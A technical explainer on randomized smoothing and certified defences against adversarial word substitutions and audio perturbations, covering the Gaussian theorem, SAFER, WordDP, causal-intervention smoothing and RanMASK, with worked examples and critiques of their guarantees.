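# Randomized smoothing for text and speech systems: certified defences against adversarial text and audio

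## How randomized smoothing works, and what text and speech change

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers (programs that give an input one label from a fixed list) whose answer provably stays the same under any small enough change to the input. It runs an ordinary classifier on many copies of the input, each altered by random noise, and returns the most common label. The larger the winning label's lead, the larger the change the proof covers. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in 2018 and 2019. It suits images well because a picture is a fixed grid of numbers, and adding a little to each number gives a slightly different picture. It suits text and speech less well, and attempts to extend the proof to them have had to change the noise, the mathematics or what is proved.

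### Adversarial examples in text and audio

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The review complains of an excellent film struggling to get out of "this horrible film", and the classifier correctly labelled it negative with 65.8% confidence. When a search program replaced only "horrible" with "gruesome", the label changed to positive. This was an easy target because the classifier was unsure to begin with, and reviews it had labelled with 100% confidence took a dozen or more swaps. If each word can be replaced by a handful of near-synonyms, a typical review in this collection has about 10³¹ variants, too many to check one by one.

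Stronger models of the period were not much more robust. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that deletes each word in turn to find the ones that matter most to the model, then replaces those with synonyms until the label changes. Against BERT, then a leading language model, it cut accuracy on film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. How often a single word is enough depends on which changes the attack is allowed to make. *HotFlip* (2017), under strict constraints meant to preserve meaning, found successful attacks of one or two words for only 2% of correctly classified sentences. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most of the successful attacks needed just one substitution, though this doesn't count the texts where the attack failed. Systems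 other than classifiers are vulnerable too. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports successful manipulations of search systems, reward models (which score other models' answers during training) and generative language models, some using perfectly readable text.

Speech recognition has the same weakness. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 recordings and picked ten wrong transcripts at random for each. For every pair, they found a faint noise that made DeepSpeech, a neural transcription system, output the chosen words exactly. The noise was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. They had full access to the model and fed it the altered file directly, without a loudspeaker or microphone in between. In *Imperceptible,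 Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid the noise using auditory masking, in which one sound keeps people from hearing another, and still produced every full-sentence transcript they targeted.

### The Gaussian theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. Call the ordinary model the base classifier, f. Take an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel values, and add to every number an independent random draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Write ε for the whole list of draws. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often under this noise:

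g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest

Let pA be the probability of the most frequent label and pB that of the runner-up. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is the point with 90% of the curve's area to its left, about 1.28. The theorem is that g gives x + δ the same label as x, for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

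R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. R is the certified radius, and the guarantee for this input is called a certificate. In the image experiments, a change with a norm of 1.0 can alter one pixel by 255 brightness steps (the full range) or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

The runner-up can have at most the remaining votes, so if nothing more is known about it, pB is set to 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). The radius is 0.25σ when pA = 0.6, 1.28σ when pA = 0.9, and 2.33σ when pA = 0.99.

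The proof needs no assumption about f, which matters because nobody can say much in general about how a large neural network behaves. Consider two labels and a fixed change δ. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud shifted by δ. Suppose we know only that f gives label A to 90% of the first cloud. We then need to find the smallest share of the second cloud that f could label A.

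Imagine an opponent who may design f freely, as long as it keeps to that 90%, and who wants label A to be as rare as possible in the second cloud. The best plan is to spend the 90% on points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second, taking them in order of the ratio between the two densities. This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about the best way to test which of two distributions a sample came from. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The opponent's best f therefore cuts the space in two with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and gives label A to everything on the side facing away from the shift. Label A's share of the second cloud is then

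Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

With pA = 0.9, the worst-case f still assigns label A to about 61% of the second cloud after a shift of length σ. That share falls to one half at 1.28σ and keeps falling beyond it. The real f gives A at least as large a share as the worst-case f does, so A keeps its majority inside the radius. With more than two labels, the same argument in reverse caps the runner-up's share at Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ), and R is the distance at which this cap equals the lower bound on A's share.

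The method relies on the heavy overlap between the two clouds. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates that this overlap yields bounds that depend only on the vote share and the size of the change, whatever the model's architecture.

Earlier proofs by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues had given smaller radii for the same noise. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen and colleagues showed that the vote shares alone cannot prove a radius larger than their R, because the flat-boundary classifier would give the same shares and change its label just past R. R is a lower bound, and an actual network usually withstands larger changes, which for many inputs are much larger. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found a label-changing input within 1.5R for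 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%.

### Counting the votes

No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their certification procedure first classifies a batch of noisy copies of the input, 100 in their experiments, and takes the most frequent label as its candidate. It then classifies a fresh batch, normally 100,000 copies, and counts the votes for that candidate. It uses a separate batch because picking the label and measuring its share on the same votes would bias the share upwards. The count gives a lower bound on pA that holds with confidence 1 − α. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains. With their usual α of 0.001, the chance that the procedure returns a false radius for a given input is at most one in a thousand.

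The lower bound on pA is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the candidate received k of n votes, *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) defines the bound as the probability p at which the chance of k or more votes is exactly α. With 90 votes out of 100 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.775 and the radius is 0.76σ. If pA were known to be 0.9, the radius would be 1.28σ. With 9,000 votes out of 10,000, there is less uncertainty about pA, so the bound rises to 0.89 and the radius to 1.23σ.

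Unanimity does not remove this price. If all n copies agree, the condition becomes pⁿ = α, so the bound is α^(1/n), and no input can get a larger radius than σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) however stable the model is. At α = 0.001 the ceilings are these:

| Noisy copies | Highest possible bound on pA | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
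| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |

Certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 220,000 copies. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified at radius 1.5 for 29% of the test images. It certified none at radius 2.0, because the ceiling was 3.8 × 0.5 = 1.9.

Raising σ increases the largest radius that can be certified, but the added noise also makes images harder to classify. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certificate at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, it labelled 12% correctly with a certificate at radius 3.0, but its accuracy without certification fell to 44%. These figures depend on training the base classifier on noisy images. A model trained only on clean images may assign the noisy copies of an image to different classes.

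Certification also takes a lot of computing time. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for the standard set of 50,000 images at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes the computation needed for sampling as substantial. Answering without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies of each image, it took 0.15 seconds per image and reached 65% accuracy.

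The certificate applies to g, the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a working system answers from a finite number, so the theorem does not rule out forced abstentions. An attacker who stays inside the radius cannot make another label win the ideal vote, but can bring it close to a tie, and a system that abstains when the vote is close will then abstain often. Abstentions were a minor problem on ordinary ImageNet images (12% with 100 copies, 1% with 10,000), but an attacker could use them to shut the system down.

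### Measuring changes to text and sound

The ℓ2 norm means little for text, so researchers count changed units instead. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Counted in words, the "gruesome" review is at Hamming distance 1 from the original. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It is defined for texts of any length. For example, one insertion turns "I did not like the film" into "I did not really like the film", so the edit distance is 1. The Hamming distance between these sentences is undefined because their lengths differ. Padding the shorter one with a blank at the end gives a Hamming distance of 4, because the insertion moves every word after "not" along by one place.

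The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate (WER), which is the word-level edit distance between a transcript and the correct text, divided by the number of words in the correct text. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the system writes "turn of the kitchen lights on", two substitutions and one insertion divided by five words give a WER of 60%. A wrong transcript that is long enough can have a WER above 100%, which some authors cap at 100%.

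Work on audio usually reports the size of a disturbance relative to the recording. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels, is

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

where x is the recording and δ the added noise. At 20 dB the recording's norm is ten times that of the noise, and at 40 dB a hundred times. A lower SNR means a larger disturbance. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, reckon that people would typically find noise hard to notice above 20 to 25 dB. The 31 dB in the DeepSpeech attack compares peak levels and not norms, so the two scales do not match exactly.

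### Certified accuracy, robust accuracy and adaptive attacks

Papers on defences report two kinds of accuracy. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Robust accuracy is the share that stays correct under a particular attack. BERT's 13.6% is a robust accuracy under TextFooler, and a better attack might lower it. Robust accuracy can therefore overestimate the share of inputs that stay correct under every allowed change, while certified accuracy can underestimate it, because some inputs would survive every change within r even though the procedure cannot prove it. For the same set of allowed changes, the true share lies between the two, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

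Certificates for text can also be obtained without smoothing. Jia and colleagues computed, layer by layer, the range of values that a network could produce under all permitted synonym swaps, and trained the network to keep that range narrow. On film reviews, its accuracy under their own search attack was 75%, compared with 8% for a normally trained model. But each type of layer needs its own formulas, and they had to derive new ones for components common in language models. Smoothing needs only the base classifier's outputs, so it can be applied to a network of any design or size.

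Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used, and random defences are particularly easy to overrate. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. When the model adds fresh noise on every run, each gradient points partly in a random direction, so a standard attack may fail even if the model is no safer.

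An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence, including its randomness. To cope with the noise, the attacker usually runs the model several times on the same input, averages the gradients and steps in the average direction, a technique called expectation over transformation. Olivier and Raj averaged over 16 runs when they tested a noise-based defence for speech recognition. At an SNR of 35 dB, the standard attack produced a WER of 29% and the adaptive one 34%. This modest gap suggests that little of the defence's robustness came from disrupting the attacker's gradients. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many other defences that had looked robust in their developers' own tests. Where part of the defence has no gradient, such as a noise-removal filter, the attacker can treat that part as if it passed its input through unchanged. An attacker on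 text who works from the model's scores can similarly average those scores over the noise.

A certificate covers every change within the radius, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### What text and speech change

Gaussian noise requires an input that can change by a small amount, which words cannot do. A text system needs discrete noise, such as swapping, hiding or deleting words. SAFER, an early method, replaces words at random with synonyms. The proof still holds in outline, because the Neyman–Pearson reasoning works for any two distributions whose probabilities one can compare. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out the general version, which includes Gaussian noise on continuous data as one case. The noisy copies of the original text must still overlap with those of the altered text. If the noise never touches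 the word that the attacker changed, the two sets have no copies in common, and the votes on the first give no information about the second. The noise must therefore sometimes erase or overwrite the attacker's changes, without erasing what the classifier needs.

Distance is also a weaker guide to meaning in text than in images. A small-norm change to a photograph doesn't change what it shows, but changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", an example from *HotFlip*, reverses the verdict. A certificate covering every one-word change would require the classifier to give both sentences the same label, which would be wrong for one of them. Text methods therefore either restrict the attacker to a list of synonyms, which provides no protection against other changes, or allow a limited number of arbitrary changes and rely on the text being long enough for the remaining words to preserve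 its meaning.

Inputs also vary in length. In text, an attacker can add or remove words. The Hamming distance cannot express these changes, and noise applied position by position handles them badly. In audio, the theorem still applies, but the same radius allows a smaller average change per value in a longer recording. At the common rate of 16,000 values per second, the smoothing noise added to one second of sound has a norm of about 126σ. With 10,000 noisy copies, the radius is at most 3.2σ, so any change the certificate covers is at least 32 dB quieter than the smoothing noise. For ten seconds of sound, it is at least 42 dB quieter.

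The last difficulty is that voting works best with a small set of possible outputs, where one can win more than half the copies. A transcription system such as DeepSpeech can write up to 50 characters per second of audio, which allows more than 10⁷⁰ different strings for one second. Under noise, the votes are spread over so many slightly different sentences that none comes near a majority. One solution is to have the copies vote on a yes-or-no question about each output, such as whether the transcript is within a given WER of a reference sentence. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that give free-text answers about images, using an automatic judge to decide, for instance, whether two answers mean the same thing. The vote count can still be used to certify a radius as long as the judge is wrong less than half the time. The certificate then covers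 the answer to the yes-or-no question, but the wording of the output can change.

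## SAFER: random synonyms against word substitution

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) brought randomized smoothing to text by replacing words with random synonyms. The attacker and defender share a table that lists the permitted synonyms for each word. The attacker may replace any or all of the words with synonyms from the table, but cannot add, remove or reorder words. The defender must prove that no permitted combination of replacements changes the label.

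Jia and colleagues had used a similar table a year earlier. They built it from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near each other, adjusted to move opposites apart. The table gives each word at most its eight nearest neighbours as replacements. At test time, they used a language model to remove replacements that made the sentence much less probable. Every replacement must be a neighbour of the original word, so an attacker can't move from one synonym to the next until the meaning is lost.

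### Interval bounds

In 2019, Jia and colleagues produced the first certificates against this attacker using a layer-by-layer calculation called interval bound propagation. A text model first turns each word into a vector. For each coordinate, the method finds the smallest and largest values among the vectors for the word and its permitted replacements, which gives a box containing all of those vectors. It then carries these ranges through the network to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of permitted swaps can change the answer. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while their search attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

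The computed ranges are wider than the true ones because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the interval rule gives a range from −1 to 1. The extra width grows from layer to layer. After normal training, a convolutional network (CNN), which reads text through short sliding windows, had a certified accuracy of 0.1%. Training it to keep the ranges narrow raised this to 74.2%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

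Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, considered an attacker who may change only a few words or characters. They started the bound propagation from a tighter shape than a box and checked the results by trying every permitted change on short texts. Allowing up to three synonym swaps gave at most 5,136 variants per sentence. The exhaustive check found weaknesses that an attack had missed. In one sentence, changing "provides" to "gives" turned the predicted label from positive to negative. The gap between accuracy under attack and accuracy under the exhaustive check was larger for typos. A network trained on adversarial examples scored 74.9% under attack, but it classified only 25.8% of sentences correctly under every permitted set of up to three typos. For the network trained with interval bounds, both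 figures were 73.1%.

Neither group certified BERT. Huang and colleagues used networks with few layers and expected the bounds to loosen with depth. Zhao, Ma and colleagues later tried interval propagation on BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), but the intervals grew exponentially from layer to layer and gave no usable result. Ye and colleagues also point out that BERT takes pieces of words as input, so boxes around whole-word vectors do not fit it.

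### Two sets of words

SAFER uses only the base classifier's outputs, so it works regardless of the classifier's depth or whether it splits words into pieces. Each word has a synonym set, which contains the replacements the attacker can use, and a perturbation set, which contains the words the defender's noise can produce. The perturbation set is usually much larger.

To build the perturbation sets, SAFER links every pair of synonyms and groups all words connected by a chain of links. A word's perturbation set consists of the 100 members of its group whose vectors are most similar to its own, or the whole group if it has fewer than 100 members. To make a noisy copy of a text, SAFER independently replaces each word with a member of its perturbation set, chosen uniformly at random. The set includes the original word, so a word with a full set of 100 has a 1% chance of staying unchanged.

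The larger sets make the noise around a word more like the noise around its synonyms. Suppose the defender used only synonym sets, with "film", "movie" and "picture" for "film", and "movie", "film" and "flick" for "movie". A third of the noisy copies of a text containing "film" would have "picture" in that position, but none would if the text had "movie" there instead. With 100 words in each set, a few mismatches matter much less. In a group of 100 or fewer words there are no mismatches, because every word has the same perturbation set, so swapping one for another doesn't change the distribution of noisy copies.

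The size limit is necessary because some groups are huge. When Jia and colleagues followed the links in their table, 19,122 of 50,000 words fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Random substitutes drawn from that whole group would erase the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect.

### What the vote proves

For each word, take the permitted synonym whose perturbation set has the least in common with the word's own. The shared fraction is the word's overlap, q. If both sets have 100 members and share 97 of them, q is 0.97. Now let the attacker replace up to R words, and define

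B = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

using the R smallest overlaps in the text. SAFER's first theorem is that the attack can raise or lower any label's share of the votes by at most B.

The product of the overlaps is the smallest share of the original's noisy copies that the altered text could also have produced. Both texts produce each shared copy with the same probability, and the base classifier labels it the same way whichever text it came from. Only the remaining copies, at most a share B of the total, can therefore make the results for the two texts differ. The Neyman–Pearson argument is simpler here than with Gaussian noise, where the ratio between the two densities varies from point to point. In SAFER the ratio is 1 for shared copies and zero or infinite for all others, so the worst case is found by subtracting B.

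At worst, the winning label loses B and the runner-up gains B. The certificate therefore requires

pA − pB > 2B

If a text has two possible labels and twenty replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.97, the product of the overlaps is 0.544. B is then about 0.456, so the gap must exceed 2B, or 0.91, and the winning label needs more than 95.6% of the votes. With 22 such words, it needs more than 98.8%. With 23, 2B is 1.007, which is larger than any possible gap, so the text cannot be certified even if the vote is unanimous. If the attacker could swap only five words, certification would be much easier because the gap would only have to exceed 0.28.

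These figures assume that the vote shares are known exactly. Ye and colleagues estimated them from 5,000 noisy copies and accepted a 1% chance of a false certificate. With two labels, they must therefore subtract 0.046 from the measured gap. Certifying the text with 20 replaceable words then requires at least 4,897 of the 5,000 copies to get the same label, and certification already becomes impossible at 22 such words.

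Film reviews are often much longer than this. If an attacker may replace 200 words, a certificate is possible only when the overlaps for those words average more than about 0.9965. Long texts can reach that average only because many words have no synonyms or belong to small groups, where the overlap is exactly 1.

A second theorem shows that the bound is tight, so a better one would need information about the model beyond its votes. For any vote shares, Ye and colleagues construct a base classifier that produces them and whose shares shift by the full amount the bound allows when the attacker makes the best swaps. This classifier gives the winning label to the copies that only the original text can produce, and the runner-up's label to those that only the altered text can produce.

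### Results in 2020

Ye and colleagues tested SAFER on film reviews from IMDB and product reviews from Amazon, with an attacker who could change every word. On IMDB, SAFER with a CNN reached a certified accuracy of 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the best earlier method, by Jia and colleagues, with the same type of network. The difference is about 18 of the 1,250 test reviews and could be due to chance.

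BERT brought a clearer gain, raising SAFER's certified accuracy to 87.35%. Without a defence, BERT classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly.

On Amazon, which has five labels instead of two, SAFER gave a correct, certified answer for 24.92% of reviews, against 14.00% for the best earlier method. Ye and colleagues do not give the accuracy on unaltered Amazon reviews, so it is unclear how many of the remaining three quarters the model misclassified even without word substitutions.

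The maximum size of the perturbation set plays the part that σ plays for images. Ye and colleagues varied it for the CNN on IMDB:

| Maximum size of perturbation set | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

The classifier is accurate with small synonym sets, but the sets overlap too little to certify many of its answers. When the sets grow to 1,000 words, almost every correct answer is certified, but the noise destroys so much meaning that a third of the answers are wrong.

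### Attackers with another table

The main objection to SAFER is that the proof covers only the synonyms in the defender's table. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call this restriction unrealistic, since a defender cannot dictate which synonyms an attacker uses. TextFooler may consider up to 50 synonyms for a word, BERT-Attack uses a language model to generate replacements during the attack, and DeepWordBug misspells words. Ye and colleagues had already suggested addressing the problem by adding a symbol for unknown words to every synonym set, but they did not test it.

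Zeng and colleagues attacked SAFER on AG News, a collection of news articles with four topic labels. SAFER's accuracy was 78.6% under TextFooler, which shared its synonym table in this test. Its accuracy was 78.4% under DeepWordBug, even though SAFER's proof doesn't cover the misspellings that DeepWordBug introduces.

That second figure is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Both attacks change one word at a time and look for changes that lower the score of the correct label. SAFER's votes were so close to unanimous that a single change hardly moved them, which left the attacks with little to guide their search. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy fell to 26.1% under TextFooler and 31.9% under DeepWordBug. SAFER does not certify the averaged classifier, so these figures do not measure SAFER's robustness either. But they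 suggest that an adaptive attack, such as one that changes several words at once, could reduce accuracy far more when its substitutions fall outside the synonym table.

### WordDP

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, kept the synonym table but based the proof on differential privacy, a theory of how to release results from a database without exposing any single record. A random procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Their system, WordDP, treats the text as the database and its words as the records, and applies the same limit to any two texts an attacker could produce with at most L synonym swaps.

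If an attack can change each label's average score by at most a factor of e^ε, the prediction cannot change when the top label's score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. With two labels, this requires a top score above 73% at ε = 0.5, 88% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 1.5, and almost no IMDB review met the 95% threshold.

WordDP averages the scores of random texts within L word substitutions of the input, giving more weight to texts whose scores are close to the input's. It took 6.25 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 230 seconds for SAFER.

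The guarantee is weaker than it appears because the proof assumes that all words in a synonym set have the same synonyms. Real synonym tables rarely meet this condition, and merging linked words to meet it can put "good" and "bad" in one set. The proof also compares the original and altered texts as if both drew their random variants from the same collection. In use, the system would receive only the altered text and draw variants from around that. The two collections match only if L covers every replaceable word. WordDP's certificate is therefore conditional, meaning that it holds only if an unproved assumption is true.

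The experiments give further reason to doubt WordDP's certificates. WordDP classified almost all unaltered AG News articles correctly, so if the certificates held, it should have done the same for attacked versions of certified articles. At its best setting, it classified only 71.9% of these correctly, compared with 97.2% on IMDB. The attack took its replacements from WordNet, a large lexical database, so some may have been missing from the defender's table.

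### Causal-intervention smoothing

Zhao and colleagues combined interval bounds with Gaussian noise. A shallow CNN, the encoder, first turns the whole text into a vector. Interval propagation, which works well on so few layers, bounds how far any permitted combination of synonyms can move this vector. The system then adds Gaussian noise to the vector many times and passes each noisy version through a decoder to BERT, which predicts a label. The Gaussian theorem uses the label counts to calculate a certified radius around the vector. If the radius is at least as large as the interval bound, no permitted swap can change the answer.

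Training pushes the distance below the radius, so the encoder learns to place synonymous texts close together. Sampling still limits the radius to about 3.5 with σ = 1 and 30,000 noisy copies, so a text gets no certificate if swapping in synonyms can move its vector further than that.

The method's name comes from the argument that led to it. Professional film critics may use more jargon and also write harsher reviews, so a classifier can learn to treat jargon as a sign of a bad review. An attacker can then get a favourable review misclassified by adding jargon to it. Zhao and colleagues interpret the noise as cutting the link between style and verdict. The certificate depends only on the interval bound and the Gaussian theorem, not on this interpretation.

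They compared the methods on the synonym table of Jia and colleagues, without the language-model filter:

| Method | Certified accuracy, IMDB | Certified accuracy, Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (CNN) | 68.60% | 83.81% |
| SAFER (BERT) | 69.20% | 80.63% |
| Causal-intervention smoothing (BERT) | 76.45% | 90.58% |

SAFER's result on IMDB is 18 points below the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues reported, although both experiments used BERT. Zhao and colleagues describe the synonym table used for the lower result as more complicated than SAFER's own, and they attribute SAFER's losses to perturbation sets that group unrelated words. A certified accuracy for synonym swaps therefore means little unless the synonym table is known, and figures from different tables are not comparable.

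### Later work

Research on certificates without random sampling has continued, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) addresses transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Interval bounds are better suited to models such as Mamba, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) proved that carrying the summary forward in such models adds no slack to the bounds beyond what arises in computing each step. Some of their certificates hold no matter how many times a stretch of altered text repeats before the document. For synonym swaps, they too used lists of up to eight neighbours per word.

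*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tries to use synonyms as noise without restricting the attacker to a synonym table. It keeps a random selection of the words in a prompt, replaces the others with synonyms, and certifies against a number of changed words, whatever the attacker changes them to. But the attacker's word has synonyms of its own. If the attacker changes "good" to "bad", the noise may turn "bad" into "poor", and the attacker still influences the prompt. The formula includes a factor between 0 and 1 for how reliably the replacements restore the original meaning, but no value in that range accounts for copies that the attacker can still influence after the replacement. This certificate is therefore conditional too, because covering substitution by any word at all requires noise that removes every trace of the attacker's word.

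## RanMASK: hiding most of the words

Hiding a word removes it completely, whichever word the attacker put there. A vote over copies of a text with most of their words hidden can therefore yield a certificate against any word replacement, without a synonym table. The method was first developed for images by Levine and Feizi (2019) in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. They considered an attacker who changes only a few pixels but may change them completely. Their method, randomized ablation, keeps a small random selection of the pixels, blanks out the rest and classifies what remains, then repeats this thousands of times and takes a vote.

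On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel handwritten digits, the best setting kept 45 pixels per copy. The smoothed classifier labelled 96.7% of the digits correctly, and for at least half of all test digits, its answer provably stayed correct under any change to eight pixels. On ImageNet, the corresponding figure was 16 pixels. A method from the same year that overwrote pixels with random values reached four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet. The classifier can tell which pixels are missing when they are blank, whereas random values look like real pixels.

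Zeng and colleagues applied the method to text in 2021 as RanMASK, and Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, published the final version. RanMASK keeps a few randomly chosen words and replaces each of the others with a mask symbol. BERT and related models learned language by predicting masked words, so they handle masked text fairly well, and Zeng and colleagues trained them further on masked examples of each task. The certificate covers replacement by synonyms, misspellings or unrelated words, but changes are counted position by position, and deleted words aren't covered. Inserted words are also a problem, because the defender would need to know where they were added to realign the two texts.

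### The chance that an altered word shows

Suppose a text has h words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker has altered d. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of the C(h, k) possible selections of visible words, C(h − d, k) avoid all the altered ones. The chance that a copy shows at least one altered word is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

A copy that shows no altered word is the same as the original text would have given, so its vote cannot change, as with SAFER's shared copies. At worst, all the other copies had voted for the winning label and now vote against it, which costs that label a share Δ of the votes. The certificate therefore requires

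pA − Δ > ½

where pA is the winning label's share on the original text.

Take a text of 40 words, four of them visible in each copy. If the attacker alters two words, the first visible word is unaltered with probability 38/40, the second with 37/39, the third with 36/38 and the fourth with 35/37. The product is 0.81, so Δ is 0.19. Larger attacks give the following figures:

| Words altered | Chance that at least one shows | Vote share needed |
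|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 69.2% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 85.5% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 92.7% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 99.3% |
| 7 | 0.55 | impossible |

Even a unanimous vote certifies at most six words. The limit is still six for a longer text if RanMASK hides the same proportion of it, such as by leaving 40 of 400 words visible. If a classifier can still tell the label from four words, leaving only four of the 400 visible raises the limit to 63, which is about the same proportion of the text as six words in 40.

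The argument applies to any kind of text or model, and *RobustMask* (2025) uses the same masking on models that rank documents for search.

### The factor β

The plain bound assumes that the winning label loses every copy that shows an altered word, although some of those copies may not have had that label before the change. Zeng and colleagues therefore introduced a factor β, the proportion of those copies that get the winning label when they are made from the original text. That label can lose at most βΔ, so the condition becomes pA − βΔ > ½. This theorem is correct for a known set of altered positions.

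β depends on the positions of the altered words, which the defender does not know. Zeng and colleagues drew positions at random, found that the average value of β was very close to pA, and used pA in its place. In the 40-word example, this lowers the vote share needed for two altered words from 69.2% to 61.9%, and for five from 92.7% to 87.3%.

But an attacker does not choose positions at random. Suppose a 40-word review has 17 favourable words and 23 neutral ones, and the base classifier outputs "positive" if at least one favourable word and no unfavourable word is visible. With four words visible, 90.3% of the copies are classified as positive. With β set to 0.903, the formula gives a lower bound of 51.7% after any five alterations, so it certifies the review against five altered words. But if the attacker replaces five of the favourable words with unfavourable ones, only 47.6% of the copies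 are classified as positive, and the label changes. Every copy that showed one of those five words had been positive, so the true β was 1.

The estimate is therefore an approximation, and a certificate that relies on it holds only if the words the attacker picks matter no more than words picked at random. A different estimate based on the vote share alone would not help. Whenever the plain bound could certify a text, fewer than half of the copies show an altered word and the winning label has more than half of the votes, so all of the copies showing an altered word may have voted for it. *RS-Del* (2023) likewise describes the plain bound as provably tight unless the certifier has more information or changes the noise. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) suggests that information about the base classifier could allow larger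 radii. A proven β would have to hold for every set of positions the attacker might choose, and five words can be chosen from 40 in 658,008 ways.

### Certified radii on news and film reviews

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, on 1,000 texts each from AG News and SST-2. AG News articles average 43 words. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, typically about 19 words long, labelled positive or negative. The researchers used 5,000 masked copies to certify each text and accepted a 5% chance of error. They report the median radius, which is the largest number of altered words at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

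| Words hidden | AG News: accuracy | AG News: reported radius | SST-2: accuracy | SST-2: reported radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

These radii appear to be one word too high. When RanMASK hides 40% of the words, a single altered word remains visible in about 60% of the copies. No vote can then certify even one word, whether β is 1 or pA, yet the reported radius is 1. The printed procedure explains the discrepancy. It starts from zero altered words, adds one each time the condition holds, and returns the first count that fails instead of the last one that passes.

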